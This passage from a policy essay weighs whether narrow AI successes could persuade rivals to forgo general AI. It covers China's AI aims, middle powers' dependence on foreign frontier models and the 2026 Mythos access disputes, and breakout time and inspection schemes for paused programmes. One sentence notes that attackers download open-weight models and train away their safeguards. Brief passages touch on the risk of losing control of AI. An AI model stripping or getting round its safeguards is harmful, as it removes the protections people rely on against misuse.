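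Leading by example can even lower global welfare. *Leadership and Climate Policy* (2021) considers a country that cuts emissions first, partly to show others how cheap this is. If the others can't see its technology, leading lowers global welfare unless they relax their own efforts only slightly in response. If they can see and copy the technology, leading still lowers global welfare unless they gain enough from copying. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because clean technology replaces dirty technology, whereas a rival can use another country's protein models and keep building general AI.

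### What AlphaFold achieved

AlphaFold is probably the most admired specialised AI system, so it is a good test of the first two conditions. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, used about 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures to measure the influence of AlphaFold 2. They linked it to 550,000 publications and almost 2 million researchers, including through papers that cite AlphaFold only via other papers. Google DeepMind (2025) counts just over 35,000 papers that cite it directly.

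Researchers who built on AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, submitted experimentally measured structures at a rate 45–49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists, and more of those structures were unlike any already known. The program seems to have made measuring structures more worthwhile, even though it can predict them.

Further from protein structures, the gains varied widely:

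- Individual researchers published 2.5% more papers and laboratories 5.1% more.
- Papers that built on AlphaFold were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles.
- Papers and researchers that built on it were 23–34% more likely to be cited in a patent.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that other leading advances in structural biology, some of which used no AI, had effects on publications and patents similar to AlphaFold's. They compared researchers with similar earlier careers, but ambitious laboratories may still have adopted AlphaFold first. Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, had support from Google DeepMind but kept control of the methods and the report.

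The first condition therefore holds for structural biology, but a government choosing a national policy would want similar results in many other fields. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis lists three things DeepMind looks for in a scientific problem: a search through a vast number of combinations, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein folding fits well because an average protein could take about 10^300 shapes, biologists had already measured some 150,000 structures, and a protein tends to settle where its energy is lowest.

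Hassabis thinks many problems fit this description, including fusion, weather and materials design, which is encouraging for narrow AI. But he also calls asking the right question the hardest part of science, and success at that task has no clear score. He said AI systems could not yet do it. A country that wanted to show that general AI adds little would need AI to remain unable to do it, or would need to show that people with specialised tools can ask the questions well enough themselves.

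### How companies and governments read AlphaFold

AlphaFold's makers, who had wanted to build general AI from the start, concluded from its success that specialised systems were not enough. Near the end of the slides for his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) called general AI "the ultimate general-purpose tool". In the 2026 interview, he said he had no doubt that foundation models, the large models behind systems such as Gemini, would form the backbone of general AI.

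Policy advisers in Britain also saw AlphaFold as a beginning. *A New National Purpose* (Boakye, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, praised AlphaFold and forecast that future systems would become ever more powerful. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) described a field that had moved in three years "from prediction to action". It promised to support automated laboratories and to look for safe ways to give scientists access to general-purpose AI tools. It also noted that companies trying to automate scientific discovery had raised almost $1 billion.

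The UK government has invested in Isomorphic Labs and cited AlphaFold as the foundation of the company's work. It sees specialised and general AI as complements, so AlphaFold's success made it want more of both. Successful specialised systems may therefore fail to persuade rivals to hold back, because a government can be convinced that they work and still see no reason to give up general ones.

AlphaGo, an earlier specialised system, may have pushed a rival into the race. After it beat the world's best Go players, the Chinese investor Kai-Fu Lee called its victories China's "Sputnik moment". In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Officials had been drafting the plan before that match, so AlphaGo was at most one cause among several. Nobody in Beijing seems to have concluded from AlphaGo's success that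 China should build only specialised systems.

AlphaFold and AlphaGo could not test the third condition, because DeepMind was pursuing general AI when it built both and so had made no sacrifice for governments to interpret. A country would send a clearer message if it gave up general AI and then produced something as impressive as AlphaFold, but nobody has tried that.

### What China wants from AI

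China is the rival that an American demonstration would most need to persuade. Its government talks about AI mainly as something to use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. It aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

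China could meet every target in AI Plus by spreading general AI more widely. A strict narrow-only policy would make the targets for agents almost impossible to reach, because agents are programs that carry out many kinds of task, and developers build them on general models. The targets therefore don't show that Chinese leaders prefer narrow AI, although an American success with specialised systems would be relevant to their goals if they mainly want productive factories and good hospitals.

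There is also direct evidence that China wants general AI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is general AI. In September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu presented a roadmap to superintelligence in which AI first learns from people, then assists them and finally surpasses them. But Wu also sells cloud computing, and the $53 billion behind the roadmap was for AI and cloud infrastructure, so his speech was partly an advertisement.

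Chinese companies' choices of what to copy may be more revealing than their executives' announcements. ChinaTalk reports that about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February came from MiniMax, which concentrated on coding agents. Alibaba's campaign, disclosed in September, involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks. These are skills of general systems, and the most useful ones for building the next general system. Chinese companies also copy specialised systems. ByteDance and Baidu have published their own versions of AlphaFold 3 while continuing to develop general models.

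Specialists disagree about how to read this mixture. In a New York Times essay of August 2025, Eric Schmidt and the technology analyst Selina Xu argued that Silicon Valley was fixated on general AI while China concentrated on using existing AI. In January 2025, researchers led by William Hannas at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had argued that the two aims could be the same. They studied Wuhan, where the authorities were putting AI into factories, shops and public administration, and described this as an alternative route to general AI, because systems can learn from the real-world data they collect there.

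Neither account gives much reason to expect that American success with specialised systems would persuade China to give up general AI. If Hannas and his colleagues are right, China's enthusiasm for applications is part of its pursuit of general AI. If Schmidt and Xu are right, China may be less determined to reach general AI first, but it has no objection to general models and will use them when they are good enough. ChinaTalk's own case for an American slowdown depends on Chinese laboratories having less to copy, not on anyone in China changing their mind.

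One advantage of persuading Beijing is that the party leadership could then order Chinese companies to stop pursuing general AI, whatever Wu and Liang wanted. An American president would probably need Congress to do the same.

### Ding's argument about spreading technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the best-known reason to think that inventing general AI first matters less than people assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through their whole economy than by leading in one new industry. That spread takes decades, because firms have to reorganise their work and a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology.

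Ding's historical cases include several countries that led in important industries but didn't gain lasting dominance. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised production more widely and became the largest industrial power. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. But the United States was better at using computers across its economy, and Japan fell behind.

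Suppose country A has an AI model that cuts costs by 20%, but only a tenth of its firms use it. Country B has a worse model that cuts costs by 10%, and half its firms use it. If the firms are similar in size, A saves 2% across its economy and B saves 5%. Bauschard makes a similar point about 2026, saying that the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

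If Ding is right, the winner's advantage is smaller than the entente side believes, and a country loses less by coming second. That helps the case for restraint in general much more than the case for narrow AI. "General-purpose" in Ding's sense describes how widely an economy can use a technology, and a general AI model fits that better than a program that predicts protein shapes. Suppose country C builds only specialised systems, each of which cuts costs by 30% but suits only 5% of its firms. Each system saves 1.5% overall, so C needs four of them, in four different industries, to overtake B. It also has to collect data and train engineers separately for each one.

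Ding's argument therefore supports a strategy of using general models widely without trying to be first to build them. China could accept it and continue with AI Plus. The main objection is that general AI may spread faster than electricity did. If AI systems can themselves redesign a firm's work and speed up AI research, adoption could take years instead of decades, and the first country to build such systems might gain an advantage that no country gained from steam or computing.

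### Signs that a demonstration was working

A demonstration would also have to persuade rivals quickly. The first version of AlphaFold did well in a blind test in 2018, but DeepMind did not release AlphaFold 2 until 2021, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson did not publish their measurements of its influence until 2025. On the earlier estimates, Chinese developers would close the American lead in general AI within about two years of an American halt. Most of the evidence for specialised systems would then arrive after China could see what its own general systems could do.

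If an American demonstration were changing minds in China anyway, outsiders should be able to see some of the following changes, though each could have another cause.

| Possible sign | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies spend a smaller share of their computing power on general models | A shortage of chips |
| They stop collecting answers from foreign coding models | Better defences at American companies |
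| Beijing replaces its targets for AI agents with targets for specialised systems | New labels for the same products |
| Officials cite results from specialised systems when they refuse to fund a general one | An attempt to keep the Americans from resuming |

If Chinese companies gave up general models while they had plenty of chips, that would be much better evidence that specialised systems had persuaded them than the same decision during a shortage. A change of policy that came before the specialised systems had produced results could not be a response to those results. A rival responding to results should switch to specialised systems first in areas such as drug design, where those systems are strongest, and keep general models longest for writing software. If it gave up general models in every field at once, the more likely cause would be an order from the top or fear of an accident.

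## Middle powers that apply AI but depend on foreign general models

Most countries use AI without having a leading general model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls such a country an AI middle power if its market, regional influence or regulations give it some say over how companies deploy their models. Japan, South Korea and India fit that description. France and Canada are borderline, because Mistral and Cohere train general models there, though with less computing power than the leaders use. Much of Google DeepMind is in Britain, but an American company owns it.

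These countries already lack much of what an actor would give up by limiting itself to narrow AI, but they lack it because they can't afford to compete, not because they think general AI is too dangerous. They also give up less than a strict narrow-only policy would require, since they can usually buy general models from abroad. Their position is most like that of a country that bans developing general AI at home but allows people to use it.

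### What four governments pay for

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a five-year budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion). It allotted 45.6 billion rupees to shared computing power, 19.7 billion to a centre for developing Indian foundation models, and 6.9 billion to applications in fields such as health care and farming. The centre got nearly three times as much as applications, though its work includes models for particular sectors.

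Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$2.4 billion for AI, including about C$2 billion for computing power and C$200 million for start-ups and the use of AI in industries such as farming and manufacturing. Later that year the government promised Cohere up to C$240 million. In *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat Canada Missed*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) says Canada's AI strategy supports Cohere and open models to reduce reliance on the United States. Canada's cyber defence agency nevertheless had access to Anthropic's most advanced model.

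In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to compete in building a national model, with about 530 billion won ($390 million) of support. The goal was to reach 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. In January 2026 the government dropped the entry from Naver, the country's biggest search company, because part of the model used parameters that Alibaba had trained.

Britain has funded specialised research more directly. Its AI for Science Strategy came with up to £137 million, and a separate Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support British AI companies. The government built Humphrey, a set of tools for civil servants' everyday office work, on foreign models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

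None of the four has settled for specialised AI alone, even though Alibaba's $53 billion investment plan is more than 40 times the size of India's whole programme. Governments want models that handle local languages well and a fallback if foreign companies stop selling. A country that banned general AI would probably face the same demands from its own citizens and would have to keep refusing them.

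### Who could use Mythos in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Britain's AI Security Institute had evaluated it before release, and Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* describes the British government as the only known body outside the United States with access at that stage. Other European governments knew little about the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that, of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that Politico spoke to, only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

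On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 countries friendly to the United States, including Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, but none in Africa or Latin America. Access to Claude Mythos went to companies and other organisations that ran important systems and met Anthropic's security requirements, so a listed country did not necessarily have a government agency using it.

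Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) said that, to comply, the company had to turn off both models for all its customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

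Buying through a different cloud company gave no protection. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cybersecurity, explains that customers on the major cloud platforms lost access at the same time because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that a few early testers, including Cisco, kept access to the preview version, while the order shut out ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

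Washington lifted the controls about two weeks later. Fable returned worldwide, but Mythos stayed limited to organisations that the US government had approved. ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), neither ENISA nor the British institute had it.

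Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until American authorities had reviewed them, as a British official confirmed in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Anthropic had twice within a month declined to submit a model for testing. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

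The direct harm was probably small. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and in June American customers lost Mythos and Fable too. But Britain had closer access than any other foreign government and still couldn't count on keeping it. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that American officials didn't intend the June order to hurt allies and hadn't seriously considered its effect on them. If he is right, a country can't protect its access just by staying on good terms with Washington.

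### Price, data, chips and security

How much a foreign supplier can charge depends on how good the alternatives are. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and cheap or open ones the "frontier premium". Suppose a hospital network gains $10 million a year from the best foreign model and $8 million from a free one. The supplier can charge up to $2 million a year. If the free model were worth only $3 million, the supplier could charge up to $7 million.

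Customers also have to let the supplier see some of their data. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. One difficulty in ENISA's negotiations was how much access Anthropic might gain to European systems while the agency used Mythos. A narrow system that runs on a country's own computers avoids both problems, and nobody abroad can switch it off.

Chips are harder to replace. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the United States and China account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. A country that trains its own model usually uses foreign chips. Narrow AI also needs chips, though often far fewer.

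In cyber defence, a country may lose access to the best models while its attackers keep ones that are nearly as good. Anyone can download open-weight models and train away their safeguards, and criminals can open accounts with American companies under false names. Restrictions on foreign users therefore hurt law-abiding hospitals and power companies more than attackers. This adds to the earlier worry about defending a country with narrow tools alone.

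Armed forces face the same dependence on a larger scale. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes how Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian ships in 2022 because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink, his satellite internet service, in that area. Hosting foreign equipment is also risky. Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026.

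### Specialising, building, pooling and bargaining

The cheapest strategy is to specialise in something the leaders need and buy general models from them. In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, Leicht recommends finding a sector that advances in AI depend on to have effects in the real world. A country with excellent robot factories, for example, could earn money whenever a general model designed something that needed building. It would also have something to withhold if the supplier cut off its access to models. But this threat only works if the supplier's government considers it, and by Leicht's account the American government did not do so in June. The leaders may also learn to make the product themselves, possibly with help from general AI.

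Other countries could try to build a leading general model. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" in a broader sense, which includes influencing and deploying the technology as well as developing it. Leicht gives the strongest argument for building a leading model. If frontier models bring decisive economic and military power and the United States is an unreliable supplier, then a country without its own model is at the mercy of those who have one. He doubts both premises but thinks events keep supporting them.

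Building a national general model is expensive, and years of attempts to get close to the frontier have failed. Even some companies near the frontier are struggling. A weaker national model could still be useful as a backup. If it could do 80% of the work of the best foreign model, suddenly losing access to the foreign one would be an inconvenience rather than an emergency. But Geist warns that many organisations can't rely on open models alone.

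Middle powers could share the cost of AI development. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* counts 73 cutting-edge models from the United States and China in 2024 and 13 from everywhere else. It recommends that the European Union and countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea run joint research, partly on alternatives to today's methods. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests an alliance of India, France and Japan, and cites Airbus and CERN as precedents. It also argues that a bloc could get better terms from Washington by threatening to switch to open-weight models.

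Airbus had time to catch up because airliners stay in production for decades, whereas a shared AI model that arrived two years late might be worth little. The bloc's members would also have to agree on where to put the data centres and who could use the model in a war. Their threat to switch away from foreign models is weakest when the frontier premium is large, which is when they would need it most.

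Governments have shown little sign of forming a single group. On 15 November, Australia, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea were among nine countries that joined the United States in an agreement to secure AI supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Nine days later, The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense center* (2026) reported a separate European effort to share good practice and prepare for advances in AI. Germany and Sweden also expected to sign the American agreement, so the two groups are not really alternatives.

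Bargaining for guaranteed access costs much less than building a general model. Geist wants Canada to use its trade talks with the United States to win equal treatment for Canadian firms or, failing that, priority over other allies. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has published a plan in which middle powers help the United States beat China and receive continued access to frontier AI in return. Such a deal would be hard to enforce, because the United States would need its helpers less once it had a decisive lead. The plan acknowledges that it is hard to say what Britain could do if it were then refused access. Helping one side to win would also make the race more intense.

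Middle powers could instead press the leading countries to slow down together. They have good reason to, because without an agreement their safety depends on a superpower winning the race without a major war, keeping control of its AI, and then respecting weaker countries' independence. If each of these had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, all three would have a 51% chance. But the leading countries can refuse. In September Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for global principles and standards for AI, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

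### Whether their own restraint lowers the risk

In the earlier example with A and B, the total risk from racing was 14%. Suppose a middle power joins them with a 1% chance of finishing first and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The total rises to 14.06%. If the middle power then gives up general AI, the risk falls by 0.06 percentage points. Similarly, in Armstrong's model, the third team's exit left the risk unchanged.

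Restraint could matter more if many middle powers were close enough to the frontier to join the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a race can become more dangerous above a critical number of competitors. A successful pooled model might push the number past that level, and not building it would prevent that. For now, most middle powers are too far behind for the leaders to worry about them.

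Control of a supply-chain step gives a country much more influence than its own narrow-only policy does. The Netherlands could stop exporting the machines that make the most advanced chips. Existing factories would keep running, so the effect would build up over several years. But China already can't buy those machines, so the ban would mainly hit the chipmakers that supply American companies. In the example, that would slow A and help B, which could raise the risk if B were the less careful developer. A ban that also covered the older machines China buys would affect the two sides more evenly, but the Dutch would lose more money and face pressure from both superpowers.

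Governments that control such steps mostly want to use them to get access to general AI. Winter-Levy and his colleagues recommend this leverage because it is useful in nearly every future they consider, and most useful when progress is fast and the best models are far ahead. IPPR's *Locked in* argues that Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint alone and should pool its strengths with other middle powers. A country that gets access to general AI by threatening to withhold a component is helping to pay for general AI. It can't use the same component to stop development unless it is willing to lose that access.

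A large coalition might do more by setting conditions for selling AI in its markets. If its safety rules made both A and B a tenth less dangerous, the risk would fall from 14% to 12.6%, a drop more than 20 times as large as the one the single middle power achieved by giving up general AI. The coalition's members could make such rules and still build general models. The rules would work only if companies valued those customers enough to comply, and might not cover a dangerous model that a company used internally before selling it.

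Testing is another source of influence. Anthropic says Britain's institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The September dispute showed how easily the American government can interrupt this work, but Britain contributed without a leading general model of its own.

### What a leading power could not copy

Middle powers that fall behind have little effect on the race. If the United States gave up general AI, that would change who was likely to win, how much China could copy, and possibly how carefully China worked. The small effect of Canadian or British restraint is therefore no guide to the effect of American restraint.

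Canada and Britain buy general models from an ally, yet they still had trouble keeping access in 2026. If the United States stopped building general models but kept using them, it would instead have to rely mainly on China or on whatever open-weight models were available. It could hardly run its military networks on a rival's service, and the open-weight models would fall further behind if their makers stopped releasing new ones.

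If the United States limited itself to narrow AI, it would start with advantages that no middle power has, including many experienced engineers and control over much of the world's chip supply. Those might get it better terms for using foreign general models than Canada could get. But Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea can accept a weaker position in AI partly because the American military protects them. The United States would have no stronger ally to protect it from a rival with general AI.

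## How quickly a restrained actor could build general AI

A leading power that gave up general AI would have no stronger ally to rely on, so it would want to know how quickly it could reverse the decision. Its breakout capacity is its ability to build general AI once it abandons restraint, measured by how long that would take. The idea comes from nuclear arms control. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 forum post, points out that the 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least one year away from a bomb.

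### What a narrow-only programme keeps

A country needs five main things to build general AI, and a narrow-only programme preserves some of them much better than others.

| What general AI needs | What a narrow-only programme keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Data centres that train narrow models | Any capacity that narrow AI doesn't need |
| Training data and environments | Stored text and scientific data | Up-to-date practice environments for agents |
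| Engineers with recent experience | People who can run large training jobs | People who have recently trained a general model |
| Algorithms | Published methods | The unpublished methods that rivals develop meanwhile |
| Evaluation and security | Guards, secure networks and protected storage | Practice in testing general systems |

Chips are the easiest to keep, because a government can store them or use them for weather forecasts. Experience is harder to keep. An engineer who has spent three years on protein models still knows how to make thousands of chips work together, but not how the newest general models are trained to carry out long tasks. Skill at evaluation may be the most serious loss, since people can't practise finding hidden abilities in a general system if they don't have one.

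A country could also keep the general models it had already built. Their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, fit on a few hard drives. If the country later resumed work on general AI, it could continue from its most advanced models instead of starting again.

### How long the training run would take

Suppose the country has 100,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 and wants to train a model using 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training makes use of about 40% of that. The run then takes:

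5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

The rival's models keep growing during those 145 days. If frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, they become 5^(145/365), or about 1.9, times as large in that time. A country that started a run as large as its rival's would finish it when the rival's latest run was about twice as large.

These inputs go out of date quickly. At the same growth rate, a frontier scale of 5 × 10^26 operations one year becomes 2.5 × 10^27 the next. Newer chips are also faster, so the table includes some that do 2.5 times as much work as an H100.

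| Chips | Operations in the run | Days needed | Growth in the rival's scale meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-class | 5 × 10^26 | 145 | 1.9 times |
| 100,000 H100-class | 2.5 × 10^27 | 723 | 24 times |
| 100,000 newer | 2.5 × 10^27 | 289 | 3.6 times |
| 300,000 newer | 2.5 × 10^27 | 96 | 1.5 times |

If the country wants to match whatever scale its rival has reached on the day the run ends, it needs enough chips to complete a run of the rival's starting size in about 83 days. With fewer chips, the run would never catch up, because the rival's scale would grow too quickly. The country would need about 350,000 of the newer chips, so even the 300,000 would be too few.

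A stockpile therefore loses value quickly when only one side holds back. The restrained country would have to increase its computing power fivefold every year to keep its breakout time at 145 days. In a mutual pause, a stockpile gains value because the frontier stays still while chips accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months. On that assumption, a follower that secretly restarts on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it restarts after one year it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7, even though neither side's models have improved in the meantime.

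### What the calculation leaves out

Training a model of that size from scratch would take at least 145 days, since that figure covers one successful run on chips already installed. If the country has sold its data centres, it must also build new ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figures of about four months for the fastest frontier data centre completed so far and 12 months for the fastest planned at gigawatt scale. Construction and training together would therefore take roughly nine to 17 months.

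The training run may also fail. Engineers who have lost touch with the field may choose the wrong settings, discover this halfway through and start again, which would add more than two months. They would still have to make the finished model useful through reinforcement learning, and then test it. These steps have no standard duration, and no country has dismantled a leading general AI programme and rebuilt it.

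AI that speeds up its own development could widen the gap further. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that AI research becomes ten times as productive per unit of computing power between the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering and the point where it surpasses human experts in every field. A returning country at the first point would therefore do research at a tenth of the speed of a rival at the second, even if it had as many chips.

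Copying would help the country catch up faster. It could download an open-weight general model on the day it changed its mind, then build on its rival's work. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work, though this figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurement. A rival that expected the country to return could limit copying by withholding its models and no longer publishing its research.

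Breakout time depends on the country's goal. It could have some general AI within days, and a model as good as its last one within months if it had kept the weights or the chips. It might never catch a rival that had used the intervening years to automate its research.

### Japan and nuclear latency

Nuclear latency is the technical ability to build nuclear weapons without having built any. In *Influence Without Arms*, a talk on his book of the same name, the political scientist Fuhrmann (2024) counts 33 countries that have developed plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium since the 1940s. Producing one of these materials is by far the hardest step in building a bomb.

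Japan is the standard example of a country that is able to build nuclear weapons but has not done so. It has a large nuclear power industry and accepts international inspections. The chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* cites a 1999 American intelligence assessment that Japan could make a crude device within a year. Other estimates range from less than six months to two years. Two former Japanese defence ministers have said this ability helps deter attack.

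A country can threaten to build a bomb if a rival provokes it, or threaten to build one and then use it. It can also come so close to building one that rivals aren't sure whether it already has.

All three are weaker than having a bomb. An attacker who expects to win in four years has little reason to fear a weapon that will take five. Iraq began a crash programme after invading Kuwait in August 1990 and hoped to have a bomb by April 1991, but the American-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out by the end of February. A restrained country would have the same problem if its rival could turn general AI into military dominance in less than the breakout time.

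Researchers disagree about whether nuclear latency deters rivals or alarms them. Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, compared measures of latency with military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that it "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Fuhrmann studied pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010, using their United Nations votes to measure how similar their foreign policies were. When one rival gained the ability to make bomb material but showed restraint, their positions became 8–12% more similar over at least the next six years, but when it was racing for a bomb, they became 10–32% less similar.

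Averaging restrained and racing countries together could hide a benefit that only the restrained ones get, which may explain part of the disagreement. But votes at the United Nations are an indirect measure of deterrence, and researchers have to judge from the outside which countries were racing. Fuhrmann also reports that restrained latent powers had fewer international crises and deterred their rivals from building bombs. Those that were racing faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

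In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) finds a "sweet spot" in nuclear latency, or how close a country is to being able to build a bomb, for countries that use the threat of building one to get concessions from Washington. The threat is empty if a country has too little latency, but if it has too much, others may doubt that it will stop even if they give it what it wants. A country five years from general AI would have a problem similar to the first, and one five weeks from it would have a problem similar to the second.

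Japan's position is still more comfortable than that of a country without general AI. A year's delay wouldn't make a Japanese bomb any less able to destroy a city, but it may leave a country's general AI far weaker than its rival's. Inspectors in Japan also have a fairly clear line to watch between making reactor fuel and making weapons. And Japan has an American security guarantee, so it doesn't depend only on its ability to build a bomb quickly.

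### Why a strong hedge makes restraint less useful

A hedge is anything a restrained country keeps so that it can return to general AI. It makes restraint easier to accept, because the country doesn't have to stay in second place forever. It also preserves the threat to resume developing general AI, and restraint depends on that threat in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

But in the example with A and B, most of the benefit of restraint came from B's extra care. Suppose B would spend an extra year on safety if it had the time. If A could catch up in five months, B could count on only five months of that year. B's extra care, and the resulting reduction in risk, can last only as long as A's breakout time. Designers of a pause therefore want long breakout times, even though a country that is hedging wants its own to be short.

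If both sides hedge, both could end up ready to race. The economist Schelling (2009) argued in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that in such a world, a dozen or more countries would have "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild nuclear weapons. Whoever finished first could coerce the others or bomb their factories, so every crisis would tempt governments to start rebuilding. He wanted analysts to ask how many weapons a government could produce and how soon, instead of whether it "had" them. For AI, the equivalent is a schedule showing what a country could train after one month, six months and a year.

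A late return would probably also be more dangerous than the original race, because the engineers would be out of practice and the government would be frightened. Suppose A's return restores the race and each side is equally likely to win. A's project now has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and B drops its extra care, so its risk goes back to 20%. The overall risk is then 25%, compared with 8.4% if A stays out and B reacts well. If there is a one-in-three chance that A returns this way, the total risk is about 13.9%, almost the same as the 14% if A had never held back.

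It is also uncertain whether the country would carry out its threat to restart. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a government gains by restarting only if the power it recovers, weighted by its chance of surviving the race, is worth more than the extra development cost plus the extra danger to everything else it values. The paper's illustrative values, which include a 40% risk of catastrophe if both sides race and 20% if only one does, give a gain of 1.2 and a loss of 0.8. If the risk from both racing were above about 53%, restarting would do the country more harm than good, and a rival that knew this could ignore the threat.

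The more dangerous a government believes general AI to be, the less believable its threat to rejoin the race. If a government accepts Tegmark's argument, keeping the ability to build general AI as a hedge makes little sense until someone solves the control problem, because winning the race would ruin that government too. The hedge suits a government that thinks general AI is dangerous but that being dominated by a rival might be worse.

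### Declared stockpiles, inspections and triggers

A country could reassure its rival by declaring the computing hardware it has kept. The *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, shows how detailed such declarations might be. The treaty would cover every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips, require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 operations, and ban those above 10^24. Although MIRI proposes these limits for a coalition, one country could apply them to itself and invite inspectors.

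The limits on chips matter as much as the limit on training. At the speeds used above, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, while 100,000 chips would need about seven hours. If a country keeps a large stockpile in one place, inspectors who visit once a month could miss a prohibited run. To prevent this, the country would have to disconnect the chips, divide them among separate sites or accept continuous monitoring.

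Each of these has drawbacks. Schelling worried that storing warheads apart from their missiles would give an enemy more places to attack, since destroying either part, or the road between them, would disable the weapon. A country that stored its chips, power equipment and models separately would have the same weakness, which matters if its rival is considering sabotage. Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing, and the speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty he developed with MIRI colleagues, acknowledges that it would be difficult to tell benign AI activity from dangerous activity.

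Inspectors can count buildings and measure electricity use, but they can't prove that a country has deleted every copy of a model's weights. Schelling observed that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. Stolen or hidden weights take up about as little room, and copying them leaves the original unchanged.

*AI breakout time* proposes a breakout time of at least two to three years, because estimates are so uncertain that a supposed three years might turn out to be one. It suggests adjusting chips and models together, so that a country allowed to keep a better model would have to keep fewer chips. Its rough guess is that keeping GPT-6 with a given number of chips might give the same breakout time as keeping the older Fable 5 with twice as many. It also proposes destroying the weights of the most capable models. The proposal is for a pause that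 binds everyone. A country that did this alone would give its rival two or three years to overtake it.

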